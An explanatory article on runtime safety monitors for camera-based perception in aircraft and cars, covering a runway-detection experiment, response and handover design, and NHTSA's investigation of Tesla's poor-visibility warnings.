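In the runway experiment of Dario and colleagues, each image must first fall within the landing cone (the cone check) and then within the limits on four image properties (the image check). The detector looks for the runway only if the image passes both checks, and the activation boxes then check the detector's internal values.

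This order follows partly from what each check needs. The cone and image checks work without the detector, so a system can skip the detector for images they reject. The activation boxes need the detector's internal values, which exist only after it has processed the image. For safety, Dario and colleagues also want the boxes applied only to images that have passed the other two checks, because whatever disturbs the detector can also disturb its internal values.

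The order of the checks affects which one records the alarm, but not which images the system accepts, because an image has to pass all three. If the position check runs first and a foggy image comes from outside the cone, the system logs a position problem and never records the fog. Engineers who want to know the cause can run all the fast checks on every image, even after one has failed.

A drift test needs the scores of all frames, before any are filtered out. If a hard limit first removes every frame with a brightness below 70, the test will underestimate how much the images have darkened. If the limit removes every frame, the test's window never fills and the test never runs.

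### Three monitors on runway images

Dario and colleagues measured the residual hazard (errors the monitor accepted), the safety gain (errors it rejected) and the availability cost (correct outputs it rejected) as shares of all test images. The residual hazard and the safety gain add up to the detector's error rate. The detector was YOLOv5-n, a small pre-trained network tuned on runway images. The researchers counted a box as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two boxes covered. A box of the right size fails this test if it is shifted sideways by 18% of its width. An image counted as wrong if it had even one missed runway or one false box.

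These are the results for the 2,212 unaltered test images. The last column follows from the published shares:

| Monitors | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Cone check | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Image check | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Activation boxes | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| Cone check and activation boxes | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
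| All three | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors cut the residual hazard almost in half, from 0.202 to 0.105. They also rejected images on which the detector was right, and these made up 31% of all images.

Most of the improvement comes from using the detector less often. Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of the images, and rejecting 41% at random would have lowered the residual hazard to 0.120. The error rate on the remaining images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Adding the image check to the other two monitors didn't lower this rate.

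Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, since their combined safety gain (0.097) nearly matches the sum of their separate gains (0.127). If the three monitors caught errors independently, their combined gain would be about 0.102, so they overlap slightly more than they would by chance.

The loss of availability is partly due to the choice of test images. About half of it (0.159) comes from images outside the landing cone, where the system isn't supposed to work. Real approaches would presumably contain fewer of these images. Inside the cone, the image check and the activation boxes together rejected 24% of the images the detector got right.

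The experiment also treats each image separately, but a landing produces a sequence in which neighbouring images look alike. An aircraft could therefore lose the detector for most of its approach to an unusual runway. If each image instead had an independent 41% chance of rejection, all ten images in a run of ten would be rejected only about once in 8,000 times. Dario and colleagues judge the availability they achieved too low for safety-critical use.

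### Noise and blur

In a second experiment, they altered the same images in five ways and at three strengths, which gave 33,180 images. The recorded positions stayed the same, so the cone check could not notice the changes. These are some of the results for the image check:

| Alteration | Error rate of the detector | Residual hazard with the image check | Share of images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
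| Mild Gaussian noise | 0.319 | 0.000 | 99.8% |
| Mild defocus blur | 0.246 | 0.173 | 34% |
| Medium defocus blur | 0.421 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.327 | 19% |
| Strong frosted blur | 0.407 | 0.124 | 72% |

Under mild noise, the image check left no residual hazard because it rejected nearly every image, including almost all of the 68% that the detector got right. A monitor that rejects everything would do equally well on this measure. The result shows that the check recognises this kind of noise very reliably, but not that it can identify which noisy images the detector will get wrong.

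The good result does not hold for other kinds of damage. Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, but the image check still rejected 19% of the images, the same share as without blur. The blur apparently leaves brightness, saturation, entropy and edges within their usual ranges. Adding the activation boxes lowered the residual hazard only from 0.327 to 0.275.

### Matching each alarm to a response

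Both experiments count a rejected image as safe, but a vehicle that rejects an image must still act. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey on robots and other machines that act in the physical world, recommends that engineers specify for every monitored condition the assumption behind it, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and the person or system responsible for resolving the event.

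For a car with a forward camera, the responses and deadlines might look like this:

| Alarm | Likely cause | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame breaks a hard limit | Tunnel entrance, flash of sunlight | Discard the output and predict from earlier frames | Before the car acts on the output |
| Unusual values inside the detector | A scene the detector handles badly | Discard the output and check with radar | Before the car acts on the output |
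| No new frames, or identical ones | Camera fault | Switch to another sensor or stop safely | A fraction of a second |
| A reading approaches the edge of the ODD | Thickening fog | Slow down, then hand over or stop | Before the car leaves the ODD |
| A window differs from the reference | Dusk, rain, dirty lens | Slow down, clean the lens | Seconds |
| Slow drift across many cars | New season, ageing cameras | Collect and label images, retrain | Days or weeks |

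Discarding an output works only briefly. If the car ahead starts to brake at 6 metres per second squared just after the last accepted frame, and the system assumes that car's speed is constant, the predicted position is off by 0.27 metres after 0.3 seconds, 3 metres after one second and 12 metres after two. Engineers therefore have to set a maximum number of consecutive rejections, after which the system switches to a stronger response.

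Slowing down gives every later response more time. If a car moves at speed v, brakes at a rate a and can see an obstacle at distance d, the time left before it must brake is

t = (d − v²/(2a)) / v

In fog with a visibility of 80 metres and with braking at 6 metres per second squared, this gives:

| Speed | Braking distance | Time left before braking |
|---|---|---|
| 108 km/h | 75 m | 0.2 s |
| 72 km/h | 33 m | 2.3 s |
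| 54 km/h | 19 m | 4.1 s |

A driver who needs three seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake can avoid a stationary obstacle only at the lowest of these speeds. A window of 64 frames at ten frames a second takes 6.4 seconds to fill, longer than any of the times in the table. A drift alarm is therefore too slow to trigger emergency braking, but it can make the car slow down before an obstacle comes into view.

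### Other sensors, people and safe stops

A vehicle can switch to another sensor only if it has one good enough for what it still has to do. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) examines this for cars that drive themselves within their ODD without relying on a person to take over. After a fault, such a car can carry on normally, keep driving with reduced abilities, or only perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over. The backup hardware needed for a given fault depends on which of these responses the designers choose.

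They rate each sensor's contribution q to a task from 0 to 1 and combine the sensors as

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) ⋯

Suppose a camera contributes 0.8 to detecting obstacles and a radar contributes 0.6, for a combined value of 0.92. If the camera fails, the radar's 0.6 is 65% of the original value. If reduced driving requires 80% and pulling over requires 50%, this car may only pull over. The combined value isn't a probability, and the formula doesn't account for common causes of failure, such as low sun that blinds two cameras at once. Ferreira and Fallahi also check each direction separately, because a car can have enough sensing overall but too little on the side where it would need to pull over. They tested the method on an invented vehicle with illustrative values, so the example shows how to reason about backups but doesn't establish how many a real car needs.

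Handing control to a person suits ambiguous situations that leave time to think. The survey notes that people react too slowly to prevent many collisions or falls, so automatic protection has to handle those. A handover message should include the hazard, the system's state, the available actions and the time left. The system should also confirm that the person has taken control. Otherwise, the person and the machine may each wait for the other to act.

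Stopping is not always safe either. The survey gives the example of a robot that is balancing or supporting a person. A car that stops in a motorway lane in fog may cause a collision, and an aircraft on approach can't stop, so its pilot would have to break off the landing and climb.

Engineers also have to specify when normal operation resumes. If an alarm starts when brightness falls below 20 and ends as soon as it reaches 20, frames that alternate between 19 and 21 would switch the car's mode ten times a second. Requiring brightness to stay above 30 for five seconds before the alarm ends prevents this. The survey recommends limiting the number of automatic recovery attempts, and resuming normal operation only once the cause has gone and whoever is responsible has given approval.

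Rejected images are an obvious source of new data for retraining, but engineers also need to label a random sample of accepted images, because these contain the errors the monitor missed. In the runway experiment, slightly more than half of the detector's errors were in accepted images.

### The investigation of Tesla's camera warnings

A US investigation of Tesla shows how much can depend on the time between a loss of visibility and the alarm. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

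In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation after four reports of Tesla crashes. The cars had encountered sun glare, fog or airborne dust, and one crash killed a pedestrian, according to Fortune's *fog dust and sun glare are causing tesla crashes and feds want answers* (2024).

NHTSA closed this first stage on 18 March 2026, having identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. It published its reasons in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

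Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had had it. This suggests that the update would have made no difference in the other six.

On the same day in March, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis and widened it from about 2.4 million vehicles to 3.2 million. In the opening summary, which has the same title, NHTSA extended its concern to the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated" and listed six more recent incidents to examine. It did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. An engineering analysis can be the basis for a recall, according to TTNews' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of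 Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026).

NHTSA defines the alleged defect as a failure of the detection system to detect a degraded state in reduced visibility and to warn the driver appropriately. It wrote that the crash data "raise concerns", but it has not found that a defect exists.

We also can't tell from these nine crashes how often the warnings fail, because the public documents don't report how often warnings came in time. There may also have been more than nine, since Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes.

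### What the regulator asked in July

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) is a letter to Tesla, dated 2 July, with 24 numbered requests. One of them divides the response to poor visibility into steps and asks how long each takes:

- from the moment an obscured view first appears until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged
- from first detection until any alert to the driver
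- from the alert until the system disengages

Suppose a car travelling at 108 km/h is 150 metres from a dust cloud when the cloud comes into view. The car will reach the cloud in five seconds. If recognition takes two seconds and the alert takes another half second, the driver has 2.5 seconds left to react before entering the cloud. An engineer who measured only the half second from recognition to alert would think the system was fast, because that measurement leaves out the two seconds recognition took.

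In the letter, NHTSA also asked for the quantities that Dario and colleagues measured. It requested the number of correct, false and missed alarms for two versions of the detection software, the alarm threshold, and the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust. It also asked for monthly mileage by driving mode, which would help to relate the number of crashes to the distance driven. A crash counts if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before it began, even if the system handed control to the driver at the last second.

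Tesla says publicly that the driver remains responsible. Fortune reported in 2024 that the company had repeatedly said the system cannot drive itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. A footnote in Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) repeats that active supervision is required and that the car is not autonomous. If drivers always watched the road, a late alert would matter less. NHTSA is concerned that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they had to step in. In the letter, the agency also asked Tesla whether certain public statements were accurate, including Elon Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

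Tesla's answers about the timing of alerts were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight other requests, including those on alert design and false alarms. In early December 2026 the investigation still appeared to be open, with no announced recall or defect finding.

### Who sets the threshold

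Engineers can measure the residual hazard and the availability cost at any alarm threshold, but choosing one also requires a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is. If an undetected error costs r times as much as a needless rejection, the average cost per image is

cost = availability cost + r × residual hazard

In the runway experiment, the activation boxes alone give the lowest loss when r is between about 1.7 and 3.9. From there to about 4.7, the cone check and the boxes together give the lowest loss. Above that, rejecting every image is best, with a loss of 0.798 because the detector is right on 79.8% of the images. Combining all three monitors never gives the lowest loss.

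An undetected error during a landing is surely more than five times as bad as a needless rejection, so by this measure nobody should use the detector, with or without the monitors. The calculation is too harsh in one respect, because it counts a slightly misplaced box as heavily as a missed runway. Still, it suggests that improving the detector would help more than changing the threshold.

Choosing r means deciding how much risk is acceptable, so the choice arguably shouldn't be left to the engineers who tune the monitor. Drivers complain about false alarms within days, but a carmaker may learn about missed alarms only through rare crashes. This can lead carmakers to set thresholds that produce fewer alarms. NHTSA asked Tesla to list every change since April 2023 that reduced false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they caused, and to report any effect on missed detections.

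In the Tesla case, the regulator asked for the thresholds only after crashes, whereas EASA wants aviation authorities to ask before approval how drift will be handled.

### Drivers and frequent alarms

Suppose visibility becomes dangerous on one trip in 500, and the monitor gives a false alert on one trip in 20. Even if it never misses a real case, the driver gets about 25 false alerts for each real one. A driver who has learned that most alerts are false may react slowly to a real one. The survey lists this kind of overload as one way monitoring can fail.

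A less intrusive alert annoys drivers less but is easier to miss. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked why, and whether Tesla had tested how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they had to intervene. It also asked whether drivers can dismiss an alert by swiping it away. The change can't have contributed to the fatal crash, which happened in November 2023, but its role in the other crashes is unknown.

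Engineers can reserve loud alerts for when the driver has to act and let the car handle weaker alarms itself, for example by slowing down a little. This keeps alerts rare, but the car also brakes on false alarms, which can surprise the driver behind.

### Faults in the monitor itself

A monitor can also fail through outdated readings, wrong thresholds or a lost connection. These failures matter more if nobody notices them. If all three runway monitors were out of service for 1% of images, the residual hazard would rise from 0.105 to 0.106. If they stopped working permanently and the system treated their missing output as "no alarm", the hazard would return to 0.202.

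To keep a monitor from failing silently, engineers can have it send a signal after each frame it checks and have the vehicle treat a missing signal as an alarm. The signal should include the frame's number, so that a monitor stuck on an old frame doesn't appear to be working. The signal shows that the monitor is running, but not that it can still recognise a bad image. To test this, engineers can occasionally give it a stored image that should trigger an alarm, without passing the image on to the vehicle's controls.

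Some faults affect both the monitor and the perception model. The two may share a camera and a processor, and activation boxes use values from the network they check. A separate sensor or processor reduces this dependence at extra cost. According to the survey, local protection also has to keep working when a central monitoring service fails, so a car should be able to brake without a response from a server.

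Software updates can also introduce faults, for example when engineers retrain the detector but keep the old activation boxes. The survey recommends analyzing every safety-relevant change to find out which tests to repeat. For a monitor, these should include a test that measures the time from the first bad frame to the vehicle's response, because an update can make the alarm too late without changing the alarm rates.
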